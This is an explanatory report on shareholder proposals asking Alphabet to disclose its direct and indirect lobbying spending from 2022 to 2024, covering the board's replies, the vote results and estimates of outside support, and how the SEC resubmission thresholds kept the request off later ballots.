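# Shareholder Proposals on Lobbying and Political Spending Disclosure at Alphabet, 2019–2026

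## What did shareholders ask Alphabet to disclose?

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, spends millions of dollars a year on lobbying in the United States and Europe. It also supports several hundred trade associations, nonprofits and advocacy groups, some of which lobby too. In 2022, 2023 and 2024, a few shareholders asked Alphabet to publish a yearly report on this activity, covering its rules for lobbying, the sums it pays, who receives them and who inside the company oversees the spending. The board opposed the request every time, and shareholders never passed it.

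The shareholders made their request through the proxy statement, the document a US company sends out before its annual meeting that lists each item up for a vote and the board's recommendation on it. The board puts forward most of these items, but investors submit shareholder proposals (which Alphabet called "stockholder proposals" until 2025). Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sets out when the company must include a proposal and when it may leave it out. The vote on a request like this one is advisory, so the board could have refused even if a majority had voted for it.

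A majority is also unusually hard to get at Alphabet because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class C shares carry none. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, which wanted equal votes for all shares, wrote in Alphabet's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2022) that the two men controlled over 51% of the votes with less than 12% of the stock.

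### Lobbying and political contributions

A company lobbies directly when its own staff, or lobbyists it hires, press officials over a law or rule. The proponents defined indirect lobbying as lobbying by a trade association or other organisation of which Alphabet is a member. They defined a grassroots lobbying communication as a message to the general public that refers to specific legislation or regulation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. An advertisement that names a bill and calls it harmful would count only if it also urged readers to act, for example by phoning their senator.

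The lobbying report request dealt only with lobbying. It did not cover political contributions, which go to candidates, parties, political committees or ballot campaigns. Most contributions concern who wins elections, while lobbying concerns what officials do in office. Different filings cover the two, and a company can be open about one but not the other.

The proponents repeatedly mention social welfare groups, which are US nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. These groups may lobby and generally do not have to name their donors publicly.

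### The text of the request

The request barely changed between 2022 and 2024. Boston Common Asset Management, an investment firm, filed it in 2022 on behalf of one of its funds. United Church Funds, a church investment manager, filed it in 2023, according to Alphabet's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), and again in 2024 jointly with the US province of the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate, a Catholic order. The 2024 version is in Alphabet's *Schedule 14A*, the SEC form for proxy statements.

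The proponents' first request was for the company's policy and procedures on direct lobbying, indirect lobbying, and grassroots communications. This is the least demanding request, since a company with written rules only has to publish them.

Shareholders went further on payments, asking Alphabet to list those it made for direct or indirect lobbying and for grassroots lobbying communications, with the amount and recipient of each. The wording covers payments "used for" lobbying, which most naturally means the lobbying share of a membership fee rather than the whole fee. If Alphabet paid an association $1 million in a year and the association spent 30% of its dues on lobbying, the report would show $300,000 next to that association's name. Alphabet could not calculate this figure from its own accounts alone, because it would need to know how each group spends its income.

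The proponents also asked Alphabet to describe how management and the board decide on and oversee these payments. This differs from the policy item because a written procedure may not show who approved a given payment or whether any director looked at it.

The request covered lobbying at the local, state and federal levels. It did not mention lobbying abroad, although the supporting statements complained about Alphabet's spending in Europe. The text says that lobbying "includes" efforts at the three US levels, so it arguably covers foreign lobbying too, but a company reading it narrowly could have left out lobbying in Brussels. Alphabet was to give the report to a board committee, post it on its website and update it every year. The committee was one of the few things that changed. It was the Audit Committee in 2022, the Nominating Committee in 2023 and the Governance Committee in 2024.

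The request would not have required Alphabet to lobby less, leave an association or defend a position, and it did not single out any subject. An alignment report is narrower because it covers only whether a company's lobbying agrees with a particular commitment. Other Alphabet shareholders requested one on climate in 2022 and 2023.

### What public filings already contain

A good deal of Alphabet's lobbying is already on the public record, but it sits in several places that do not join up.

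Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports that give their total lobbying spending for the quarter and list the issues and bills they lobbied on. For example, Alphabet pointed out in its reply to the climate lobbying proposal that its report for the last quarter of 2021 covered the CLEAN Future Act and other clean energy legislation. Anyone can add up the quarterly totals, and the proponents presumably did this to get their federal figures. But companies do not split the total by bill or by association, and they need not state which side of a bill they took.

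State disclosure rules vary. Alphabet wrote in 2024 that, depending on the jurisdiction, its filings list the employees who lobbied, the expenses, the issues or the outside lobbying firms. That is compatible with Boston Common's description of state disclosure as "uneven or absent". The proponents' numbers suggest that the record is patchy. California was the only state for which they gave a dollar figure, and in later years they gave only the number of states where Alphabet lobbied.

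Election filings show donations by NetPAC, Google's employee-funded political action committee, and state and local filings can show corporate gifts to candidates. None of these filings show lobbying costs.

Organisations that lobby the EU institutions report their estimated yearly lobbying costs as a range in the EU Transparency Register, a public database. For 2022, the proponents quoted €5,500,000 to €5,999,999 for Alphabet. These ranges are precise enough to rank companies but too coarse to track small changes from year to year.

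The large gap in this information is the money that passes through other organisations. An association reports its own lobbying total, and Alphabet lists the groups that receive the most substantial support from its US policy team. A reader can learn that Alphabet supports the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, and that the Chamber spends heavily on lobbying, but can't learn from these sources how much Alphabet pays the Chamber or how much of that money funds lobbying. Anima Sgr, an Italian asset manager, gave this as a reason for backing the request in 2023. Its statement appears in *Lobbying report at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in the resolution database of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network. Outsiders can learn even less about money given to social welfare groups, because those groups generally don't have to identify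 their donors either.

The amount of undisclosed money is unclear. The proponents cited a 2019 article in The Intercept, a news site, for the claim that third-party groups may spend at least double what they report. That estimate is about business groups in general and does not measure what Alphabet gave them.

### The proponents' figures

Each year's supporting statement opened with, or soon came to, a set of spending figures.

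| | 2022 proposal | 2023 proposal | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | $93,960,000 (2015–2020) | $105,845,000 (2015–2021) | $119,029,000 (2015–2022) |
| State lobbying | $1,895,971 in California (2015–2020) | At least 38 states (2021) | At least 39 states (2022) |
| Lobbying in Europe | €5,750,000 (2020) | €6,000,000–6,499,999 (2021) | €5,500,000–5,999,999 (2022) |
| Organisations Alphabet lists as supported | 378 (for 2020) | 369 (for 2022) | 368 (for 2022) |

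The totals in the federal row are cumulative from 2015, so their rise doesn't mean that annual spending grew. Subtracting each total from the next gives about $11.9 million for 2021 and $13.2 million for 2022. By the proponents' figures, Alphabet therefore spent less on federal lobbying in each of those years than its 2015–2020 average of about $15.7 million a year.

The 2023 and 2024 statements both date their count of organisations to 2022, but one gives 369 groups and the other 368. Either the list changed between the two readings or one of the dates is wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to the argument that Alphabet named several hundred recipients and gave no amounts. The European figure for 2020 looks like the midpoint of a register band, so it is less precise than it appears.

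The proponents also cited the combined federal lobbying spending of the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. The total since 1998 was given as over $2 billion in the 2022 text and over $2.2 billion by 2024. Because it covers all members of both groups over about 25 years, it gives some idea of the groups' size but almost no indication of how much Alphabet contributed.

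### Why the proponents wanted the report

The shareholders argued mainly that Alphabet's reputation could suffer if it paid groups that lobbied against positions it publicly supported, and that they could not judge this risk without knowing the payments. In 2022 Boston Common said that Alphabet favoured action on climate change while the US Chamber of Commerce and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had undermined the Paris climate accord. It also noted that Alphabet had signed a statement against state voting restrictions while the Chamber lobbied against the For the People Act, a federal voting bill. United Church Funds later cited payments to "dark money groups" that opposed antitrust regulation, and the Business Roundtable's lobbying against the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 US law that included large climate subsidies.

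Alphabet does not belong to the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislatures. But in its statement on Alphabet's 2023 ballot, United Church Funds complained that the Chamber, the technology association NetChoice and the National Taxpayers Union all sat on the group's business advisory council and so represented Alphabet there. United Church Funds also cited FirstEnergy, an electricity company that paid a $230 million fine after it funnelled $60 million through a social welfare group in a bribery scheme. It did not allege that Alphabet had done anything similar, and the example did not appear in the 2024 text.

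The climate and voting examples are better evidence because they give a concrete reason to think that the associations' lobbying can differ from Alphabet's stated views. They do not establish that Alphabet's money paid for that lobbying, since a large association works on many subjects and takes dues from many companies. That uncertainty is an argument for the report, but one lobbying figure per association would not have resolved it. The proponents asked for amounts and recipients, and the amount paid to the Chamber would not show which bills the money helped to fight.

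### The ballots before and after 2019

Requests of this kind were not new in 2022. Alphabet's *Notice of 2017 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2017) lists both a lobbying report and a separate political contributions report among that year's shareholder proposals, and Alphabet's *Notice of 2018 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2018) has a lobbying report again. The board recommended a vote against all three. The subject then disappeared from the ballot for three years:

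- 2019: None of the thirteen shareholder proposals in Alphabet's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2019) was about lobbying or political spending.
- 2020: There was again nothing on either subject among the ten proposals in Alphabet's *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020).
- 2021: Alphabet's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2021) has eight proposals and none on lobbying or political spending, the nearest being requests for reports on charitable contributions and on the risks of anticompetitive practices.
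- 2022: Boston Common's lobbying report request shared the ballot with a climate lobbying proposal.
- 2023: United Church Funds' lobbying report request appeared with a second climate lobbying proposal and a "congruency report" proposal.
- 2024: United Church Funds and the Missionary Oblates filed the lobbying report request, and another group asked for disclosure of directors' political and charitable giving.
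- 2025: The general lobbying report was no longer on the ballot.
- 2026: The general lobbying report did not return.

The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, asked Alphabet for a congruency report analysing whether its voluntary partnerships with what it called "globalist organizations" were consistent with the company's duty to its shareholders. The think tank used the term for bodies that bring businesses, governments and campaign groups together for social and political ends, and named the World Economic Forum, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Business Roundtable. It accused the board of concealing these partnerships. Alphabet answered that its policy website listed the Business Roundtable, and that working with an organisation did not mean endorsing its whole agenda.

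The National Center's request overlaps somewhat with the lobbying report, since United Church Funds also objected to the Business Roundtable, though for quite different reasons. The National Center wanted the board to justify the relationships. It did not ask Alphabet to disclose payments or recipients, so a report could have met its request without including any dollar figures.

In 2024 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, proposed that the board require all director nominees to disclose their personal political and charitable giving each year, for publication with the proxy statement. Ideally the disclosure would list gifts to federal and state candidates and political action committees above $999 a year over the previous ten years, and gifts to nonprofits above $1,999 a year over the previous five. The group argued that shareholders needed this information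 to judge whether the board suffered from "partisan capture". Alphabet replied that such disclosure was uncommon, that it could deter qualified candidates, and that directors' private donations do not indicate the company's political activity. The last objection was sound, because the proposal covered only the directors' own money and would have revealed nothing about Alphabet's spending.

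## What did the board answer, and did existing disclosures meet the request?

The board gave much the same answer in all three years. It said Google's public policy website already contained much of the information the proponents wanted, that directors and senior managers oversaw the company's political activity, and that Alphabet scored highly on an outside index of disclosure. The board was largely right about oversight. Its other two arguments are weaker because neither addresses the money Alphabet pays to groups that lobby.

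### The board's statements from 2022 to 2024

In Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022), the board responded mainly by pointing to the company's website. It said the website disclosed the company's lobbying policies and management structure, its positions on key issues, its lobbying reports and political contributions, and the groups that its US policy team supported most. It added that Google made hundreds of state and local filings.

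The proposals requested amounts and recipients, and the board responded with a list of recipients. It claimed only that the website contained "much of" the requested information. It did not mention the amounts Alphabet paid to trade associations in any of the three years, or give a reason for not publishing them.

In 2022, the board said that a committee of directors reviewed political spending, and that the vice president for government affairs worked with Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, who reported to the chief executive. It also pointed to the CPA-Zicklin Index, a yearly score of how fully large US companies disclose political spending. Alphabet had been in the index's top category, "trendsetter", for three years in a row by 2022 and five by 2024.

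The board's wording changed slightly each year. In 2022 it listed donations to candidates under "lobbying expenditures", which mixes up two kinds of spending. In 2023 Alphabet described the two separately. It also gave more prominence to a rule that trade associations may not use Google's money for "political expenditures", and described a compliance team that trained staff and ran an approval process for political contributions.

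The most useful addition came in 2024, when the board said that a committee of directors also reviewed lobbying by Google's government affairs team every year. Its earlier statements had described a review of political spending without mentioning lobbying. The addition answered part of the request, since the proponents had asked how the board oversaw lobbying payments. That same year, the board stopped saying that the website gave Google's positions on policy issues and said only that the website listed the issues.

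### What Google publishes

The website's main page is Google's *Transparency* page, which the company last updated in February 2026. Google has changed some details since the votes, but the page still has the main parts the board described in 2024.

Google links to several years of its federal lobbying reports but does not collect its state and local reports in one place. It says it files those reports wherever it lobbies, and that the public can read them in places with an online portal. A shareholder who wanted a national total would have to search state by state.

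The federal figures may also be too low. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025), a press release from a US watchdog group, Google used an obscure legal strategy to keep lobbying by its executives out of its federal disclosures. If the group is right, the public record is incomplete even for direct lobbying, which it otherwise covers best.

**Associations and other groups.** Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists several hundred organizations. They include the US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable, NetChoice, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. The list also includes the Alvin Ailey Dance Foundation and the Oklahoma Mural Syndicate, presumably for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

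Google lists the groups without amounts and does not mark which ones lobby. It says these groups received the "most substantial" contributions from its US policy team, but not how large a contribution has to be to qualify. The list also leaves out groups paid only by other teams, so it might not include a trade association in Brussels.

Google forbids trade associations and other tax-exempt groups, including social welfare groups, to spend its money on "political expenditures", and sends them a letter about this with every payment. It reserves the right to stop all payments if its annual review finds that a group has broken the rule.

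Where the law allows, Google gives company money to state and local candidates, parties and committees. It also gives to "527 organisations", political groups named after a section of the tax code, such as the associations that help elect governors. Every quarter, it updates a public report of these contributions, which goes back to January 2016. Google says it has never used company money for independent campaigning for or against a candidate.

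In 2006, Google set up NetPAC, a separate political action committee that collects donations from employees and passes them on to candidates. A board of employees decides who receives the money, and NetPAC reports its donations monthly. Until 2025 it gave only at the federal level, but it now also supports some state candidates and committees.

Karan Bhatia, who heads government affairs and public policy, oversees the US team and works with Walker. At board level, oversight is the responsibility of the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, whose members are all independent directors. Alphabet shortened the committee's name to "Nominating Committee" in 2022 and later to "Governance Committee." The committee reviews political spending, NetPAC's contributions and the rule on political expenditures, and it reviews lobbying once a year.

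Google is therefore most open about elections, which the lobbying report request did not cover.

### The request, part by part

The table compares the request with what Google published as of early 2026.

| Part of the request | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and procedures for direct lobbying | Partly met | Google says who runs and checks its lobbying and mentions approval processes, but does not set the procedures out |
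| Policy and procedures for indirect lobbying | Partly met | Google explains its view of membership and its rule on political expenditures, but not how it chooses groups or responds to their lobbying |
| Policy and payments for grassroots lobbying communications | Not met | Google's page has nothing on them |
| Payments for direct lobbying | Partly met | Google links to its federal reports, while state and local figures are scattered |
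| Payments for indirect lobbying | Not met | Google names recipients but gives no amounts |
| Oversight by management and the board | Met | Google names the executives and the committee, and the committee reviews lobbying yearly |
| How managers and directors decide on payments | Partly met | Google describes approval of political contributions, but not who approves an association's dues |

Of these parts, the payments for indirect lobbying matter most, because the proponents' main worry was that Alphabet might be funding lobbying against its own positions. Alphabet published none of the payment amounts.

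I would also treat "met" for oversight with caution, because Google says that the committee reviews lobbying but does not say whether directors see what each association receives.

### Does the ban on "political expenditures" cover lobbying?

If associations could not lobby with Alphabet's money, its indirect lobbying spending would be zero, and the company would have a good answer to the proponents.

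In its 2023 statement in the PRI database, the asset manager Anima objected to the missing payment figures and said Alphabet had not made clear whether the ban on political expenditures included lobbying expenses.

The ban very probably covers only elections. Google does not define the term on its page and sometimes writes the broader "political activities" instead. But in its 2023 reply to the climate lobbying proposal, Alphabet told shareholders that it worked inside trade associations, including the Chamber and the Business Roundtable, to support advocacy for climate policy. It would be strange for Alphabet to join associations partly for their influence on legislation and then forbid them to lobby with its dues. If it did forbid this, the board could have settled the dispute by saying so.

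### What the CPA-Zicklin Index measures

The Center for Political Accountability, a US nonprofit that presses companies to disclose their election spending, produces the index with the Zicklin Center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Researchers read each company's website and answer 24 questions about the company, such as whether it publishes the names of the candidates it funds and the amounts, and whether a board committee reviews the spending. They then convert the company's score, out of a possible 70 points, to a percentage.

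Alphabet scored 97.1 in the Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025), compared with an S&P 500 average of 60.4. It lost two points because no board committee approves, rather than just reviews, its political spending. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) still used the 2025 edition of the index.

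This is a very good score, but the index measures disclosure and oversight of election spending. After companies cited their scores in opposing shareholder proposals on lobbying disclosure, the Center for Political Accountability published a statement clarifying that the index does not cover lobbying. The statement did not name Alphabet, but Alphabet's board had cited its score in this way in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Anima had already objected in 2023 that the index does not cover lobbying.

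A second problem is how the Center awards points. Three of its questions, worth 14 of the 70 points, cover whether a company discloses its payments to trade associations and other tax-exempt groups, and what those groups then pay to others. Alphabet earned all 14 points with the mark "not applicable". The Center gives full points on these questions to any company that forbids such groups to use its money in elections, since there should then be no election spending to disclose.

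That is reasonable in an index of election spending, but Alphabet received a fifth of the available points for a ban, while proponents of the lobbying proposals were asking for figures.

Companies can also earn the points by publishing the payments, as Visa and the energy company Sempra did. For trade associations, the Center expects these companies to list every nondeductible payment, with the amount for each association. Under US tax law, the nondeductible part of dues includes the share the association spends on lobbying as well as on elections. A company that publishes this list therefore discloses something close to what Alphabet's shareholders requested. Alphabet got the same marks without publishing such a list.

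### The case for the board

The board's case was stronger than its reliance on the index suggests. Shareholders can find out who is responsible for lobbying at Google, which directors review it, how much the company reports spending in Washington, and the names of several hundred groups the company supports. A new report would have repeated much of this information.

The board never objected to the cost of the lobbying report, though it did raise cost against other proposals. In 2022, Alphabet told shareholders that reports on water and on the physical risks of climate change would not be an effective use of company resources. It also called the proposed climate lobbying report "unnecessary and duplicative", which is close to an objection to cost.

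The climate lobbying proposals asked for a report "at reasonable cost, omitting proprietary information", but the general lobbying request lacked these usual limits. Alphabet could therefore have argued that working out the lobbying share of several hundred payments would be expensive, or that some of the amounts were confidential.

I doubt the cost would have been large for a company of Alphabet's size. It must already know what it paid each group, and trade associations commonly tell members which part of their dues is nondeductible. Covering small grants to charities and arts groups would have taken more work, but Alphabet could have begun with the groups that lobby most.

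The board's other serious argument was that belonging to an association does not mean agreeing with all its positions. It made this argument in its replies to the climate lobbying and congruency report proposals, but not in its replies to the general lobbying report proposals. Alphabet said it respected associations' right to set their own agendas and could do more by taking part, citing the Chamber's climate task force, which it had helped found. It also said it assessed whether its association memberships fitted the goals of the Paris Agreement, but it gave no results and named no association whose lobbying it disagreed with.

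I think this is a fair defence of staying in the Chamber. A large company has business before Congress on tax, trade, copyright and much else, and if it quit every group it disagreed with on something, it would belong to very few. Publishing the amounts could also mislead people, because a large payment to the Chamber might look like support for everything the Chamber does.

But the proponents had asked only how much Alphabet paid these groups. Shareholders have more reason to want that figure when Alphabet has less control over what the groups lobby for.

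## How did shareholders vote, and why did the lobbying report leave the ballot after 2024?

The proposal for a lobbying report won 18.98% of the vote in 2022, 17.85% in 2023 and 15.35% in 2024. Other shareholders were fairly evenly split, but the totals were low because Alphabet's founders control more than half of the votes. The low totals are also very probably why the proposal left the ballot. Once shareholders have voted on a proposal three times in five years, the company can exclude it unless it won at least 25% in the most recent vote.

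### The results

The percentages below are votes for as a share of votes for and against, excluding abstentions. Alphabet split its shares twenty for one in July 2022, so percentages, unlike vote counts, can be compared across that date.

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Lobbying report | – | – | 18.98% |
| 2022 | Climate lobbying | – | – | 19.04% |
| 2023 | Lobbying report | 2,275,998,621 | 10,473,643,536 | 17.85% |
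| 2023 | Climate lobbying | 1,813,942,162 | 10,968,228,804 | 14.19% |
| 2023 | Congruency report | 55,512,414 | 12,723,842,969 | 0.43% |
| 2024 | Lobbying report | 1,927,513,885 | 10,628,195,314 | 15.35% |
| 2024 | Directors' political and charitable giving | 35,754,406 | 12,597,275,138 | 0.28% |
| 2025 | Child safety lobbying | 655,009,180 | 11,809,938,038 | 5.25% |

The vote counts come from Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), *Form 8-K* (2024) and *Form 8-K* (2025). The 2022 climate result comes from PRI's *Climate lobbying proposal at Alphabet*. Shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals in 2026, none about lobbying, according to Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026).

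The two requests from conservative groups, on congruency and on directors' giving, got almost no support. The founders' votes don't explain this, because the request about directors' giving won less than 1% even with all Class B votes removed.

### How outside shareholders voted in 2024

On the record date for the 2024 meeting, which determines who may vote, Alphabet had 5,877,442,707 Class A shares and 866,994,411 Class B shares (Alphabet, 2024). Class B shares have ten votes each, so they carried 59.6% of all votes. Page held 26.7% of all votes and Brin held 25.0%, so together they could defeat any proposal.

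Alphabet does not publish results by share class. But anyone can estimate how the Class A holders voted by assuming that every Class B share went against the proposal:

1. The Class B shares carried 866,994,411 × 10 = 8,669,944,110 votes.
2. Taking these away from the 10,628,195,314 votes against leaves 1,958,251,204 votes against from Class A.
3. All 1,927,513,885 votes in favour then came from Class A.
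4. Outside support was therefore 1,927,513,885 ÷ (1,927,513,885 + 1,958,251,204), or 49.6%.

On this estimate the lobbying report lost among outside shareholders by about 31 million votes out of 3.9 billion.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a blog post from the data vendor sec-api, applies the same method to later votes and calls it conservative. For shareholder proposals, however, the method gives the highest possible estimate of outside support, because it assumes that all Class B shares were voted against. If some Class B holders did not vote, more of the votes against came from Class A, and if some backed the proposal, fewer of the votes in favour did. In either case, true outside support is below 49.6%.

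Some evidence suggests that the assumption was wrong in 2024. The proposal for equal votes per share drew 8,675,994,919 opposing votes that year, only about 6 million more than the Class B total. If every Class B share had opposed it, 99.8% of Class A votes would have been in favour. Class A holders have an obvious interest in equal voting, but 99.8% support is too close to unanimous to be believable.

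A likely explanation is that some Class B holders other than the founders did not vote. Alphabet's directors and executives and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt held about 96% of the Class B shares. The remaining 38 million shares carried 380 million votes. If nobody cast those votes, outside support falls to a more plausible 91% for equal voting and about 45% for the lobbying report. So the lobbying report probably won somewhat less than half of the outside vote in 2024.

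### Did the 2022 proposals win an outside majority?

Zevin Asset Management filed the climate lobbying proposals. In its 2023 supporting statement, included in correspondence published by the SEC (2024), Zevin wrote that the 2022 version had "earned 55.6% of the outside vote".

Another result from the same meeting gives a rough check on this. As You Sow reported in *Majority of Independent Shareholders Call on Alphabet to Address Growing Water Risks* (2022) that its own proposal won 22.6% of all votes and 64% of independent shareholders' votes. If both figures are right, independent shareholders cast about 35% of the votes. Dividing Zevin's 19.04% and the general lobbying report's 18.98% by that share gives about 54% independent support for each.

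Zevin's claim is therefore probably right, and it very likely holds for the general lobbying report too. The small difference between 54% and 55.6% suggests that the two groups excluded slightly different blocks of insider shares. But both estimates depend on how insiders voted, and the margin is thin enough that uncast Class B votes could eliminate it.

Majorities among outside shareholders were also not unusual that year. Open MIC, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology companies, put outside support for a racial equity audit at 64.3% in *Majority of Alphabet Independent Shareholders Vote To Support A Racial Equity Audit*.

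Using the 2024 Class B share count for 2023 gives a cautious estimate of outside support for the lobbying report, since the number of Class B shares tends to shrink as holders convert them to Class A. The estimate is 55.8%, or 51% after the same allowance for uncast votes. A majority of outside shareholders thus probably supported the request in 2022 and 2023, with support falling just short of a majority in 2024.

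### Why did support fall?

Support for the lobbying report fell by about 348 million votes, or 15%, between 2023 and 2024. The proposal's text barely changed, so the wording is unlikely to be the reason. Abstentions rose by only about 15 million.

One candidate is the general decline in backing for proposals of this sort. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, notes that support for environmental, social and governance proposals has fallen in recent years. Alphabet's own ballots show the decline too, but not all at once:

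| Proposal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying report | 17.85% | 15.35% | – | – |
| Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 18.02% | 18.56% | 14.29% | – |
| Report on children's online safety | – | 14.24% | 9.31% | – |
| Equal shareholder voting | 30.78% | 31.33% | 30.67% | 31.15% |

Support for the climate lobbying proposal fell by almost five points in 2023. In 2024, support for the lobbying report fell by 2.5 points, while support for the advertising proposal rose slightly. The proposals on advertising and children's safety then both lost support sharply in 2025. Support for equal voting hardly changed, so shareholders did not become more willing to side with the board on every proposal.

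The market-wide decline therefore explains only part of the 2024 result. The board may also have won over some investors with its new statement that directors reviewed lobbying every year. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that the statement changed anyone's vote.

The drop in support may also have come from a single large investor changing its mind. Early in 2024, the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock reported holding about 494 million and 415 million Class A shares, respectively. BlackRock alone could vote 372 million, more than the whole drop, so support could have fallen this far without a broad change of opinion. The vote totals don't show whether one large holder switched sides or thousands of small ones did.

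### The resubmission thresholds

Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal that "addresses substantially the same subject matter" as one included in its proxy materials in the previous five calendar years, if the latest vote was in the previous three calendar years and support fell below a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of times shareholders have voted on the subject. *SEC Votes to Change Shareholder Proposal Process*, from the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, describes the SEC's plan to raise the thresholds from 3%, 6% and 10% to 5%, 15% and 25%. The SEC adopted the higher thresholds in 2020, and they still apply.

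These levels are much harder to reach at Alphabet than at a company with one vote per share, because the founders' votes count in the total. The last column below shows the share of outside votes a proposal would have needed at the 2024 meeting if all Class B votes had gone against it.

| Votes in the past five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Outside support needed at Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
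| One | 5% | 16% |
| Two | 15% | 48% |
| Three or more | 25% | 81% |

A proposal could win the support of three quarters of Alphabet's outside shareholders and still fall short after its third vote. From 2023 to 2026, only the equal voting proposal got more than 25% of the vote, and it has returned every year.

### The climate lobbying proposal in 2024

The second threshold became an obstacle when Zevin filed a third climate lobbying proposal in December 2023, on behalf of the Sisters of Saint Dominic of Grand Rapids, a Catholic order. On 6 February 2024 Alphabet's lawyers told the SEC that the company intended to leave the proposal off the ballot. They asked for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff say they will not recommend enforcement if a company omits a proposal.

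The lawyers argued that the three climate proposals dealt with the same subject, although the wording had changed. The 2022 text concerned whether Alphabet's lobbying was consistent with the Paris Agreement, while the later texts concerned how the company found and dealt with conflicts between its lobbying and its climate commitments. Since shareholders had voted on the subject twice, the proposal needed 15% of the vote in 2023. It won 14.19%, about 103 million votes short.

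Alphabet's staff then asked Zevin to withdraw the proposal, citing the same figures. Zevin did so on 14 February, Alphabet dropped its request two days later, and the SEC closed the matter on 20 February without deciding it. Alphabet's case still looks strong, because the arithmetic was beyond dispute and the same investor had asked for much the same report each time.

### Applying the rule to the lobbying report

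The lobbying report got past the thresholds until 2025:

- For the 2022 meeting, the last vote had been in 2018, too long ago for any threshold to apply.
- For 2023, the votes of 2018 and 2022 both fell within five years. The request needed 15% and had won 18.98%.
- For 2024, the votes of 2022 and 2023 counted. It again needed 15% and had won 17.85%.
- For 2025, there had been three votes in five years. It needed 25% and had won 15.35%.

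The 2024 result would have just met the 15% threshold, but because this was the third vote, the threshold rose to 25%. To reach 25%, the lobbying proposal would have needed about 1.2 billion more votes in favour, nearly a third of all the votes that outside shareholders cast.

Alphabet could therefore refuse the request in 2025 and 2026, and can still do so in 2027, because the 2024 vote remains within the previous three calendar years. Under the present rule, the 2024 result would no longer count against the request in 2028. The climate lobbying proposal, last voted on in 2023, could return in 2027.

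Alphabet had the right to refuse the proposal, but it may not have had to. The investors who filed in 2024 could make the same calculation and may have decided not to try again. If Alphabet did refuse a new filing, it had to send the SEC a notice with its reasons, and a notice naming the lobbying report would settle the question. Until one is found, the threshold is the most likely explanation for the disappearance, but it is unconfirmed.

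Alphabet included a proposal on child safety lobbying on its 2025 ballot, which shows that a narrower request could still reach a vote. The company might have argued that it overlapped with the earlier proposals for lobbying reports. Its lawyers had cited a 2013 case in which SEC staff let the drug company Pfizer leave out a lobbying proposal because shareholders had already voted on similar ones, including proposals about political contributions. The child safety proposal received 5.25% of the vote, just above the 5% needed for resubmission after a first vote, so the resubmission rule does not explain its absence in 2026 unless Alphabet counted it together with the general lobbying requests.

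### Changes at the SEC

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff stopped giving their views on most exclusions for the season running to September 2026. A company could still get a reply by stating that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, and the staff would then say, based on that statement alone, that they did not object. The staff ended this practice too on 14 August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies must still file their exclusion notices.

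These changes cannot explain the 2025 ballot, because shareholders voted on it five months before the first change. They could have mattered in 2026, when Alphabet no longer needed to persuade SEC staff that an exclusion was sound, but they probably made little difference for the lobbying report. Staff review matters most when a ground for exclusion requires judgment, such as whether a proposal concerns ordinary business. The lobbying request was nearly identical each year and the vote count was public, so excluding it would have required little judgment.

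Investors can also challenge an exclusion in court, and more have done so since the SEC reduced its role. JD Supra's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* describes a suit that New York State's comptroller filed in March 2026 against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club over a deforestation proposal. A suit over the lobbying report would have been much harder to win because the proponents would have had to argue that a request they had made repeatedly was new.

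On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority. This would end both the resubmission thresholds and the federal duty to print proposals that clear them. State law and each company's governing documents would then decide whether the company has to print shareholder proposals. Public comments were due by 20 November, according to Newground Social Investment's *Your Shareholder Rights Are at Risk*. On 1 December McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, was still urging investors to press Congress to oppose the plan.

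If the SEC goes ahead, by 2028 shareholders may have no way under federal rules to get the lobbying report back on the ballot. They may still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting itself without a place in the proxy statement, but when someone did this at Alphabet in 2025, with a proposal about AI apps on Android phones, it received 342 votes in favour and more than 12.5 billion against.

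## How did the proposals relate to Alphabet's positions on AI and technology regulation?

The investors who requested the lobbying report in 2022, 2023 and 2024 wrote about climate, voting rights and antitrust but did not mention AI. Only the antitrust complaint concerned the regulation of technology companies. A 2025 proposal on child safety lobbying dealt with technology laws directly, but it didn't mention AI either. The connection to AI is indirect. Several groups that Alphabet supports now campaign on AI laws, and the lobbying report would have shown how much Alphabet paid towards their lobbying.

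### The antitrust campaign

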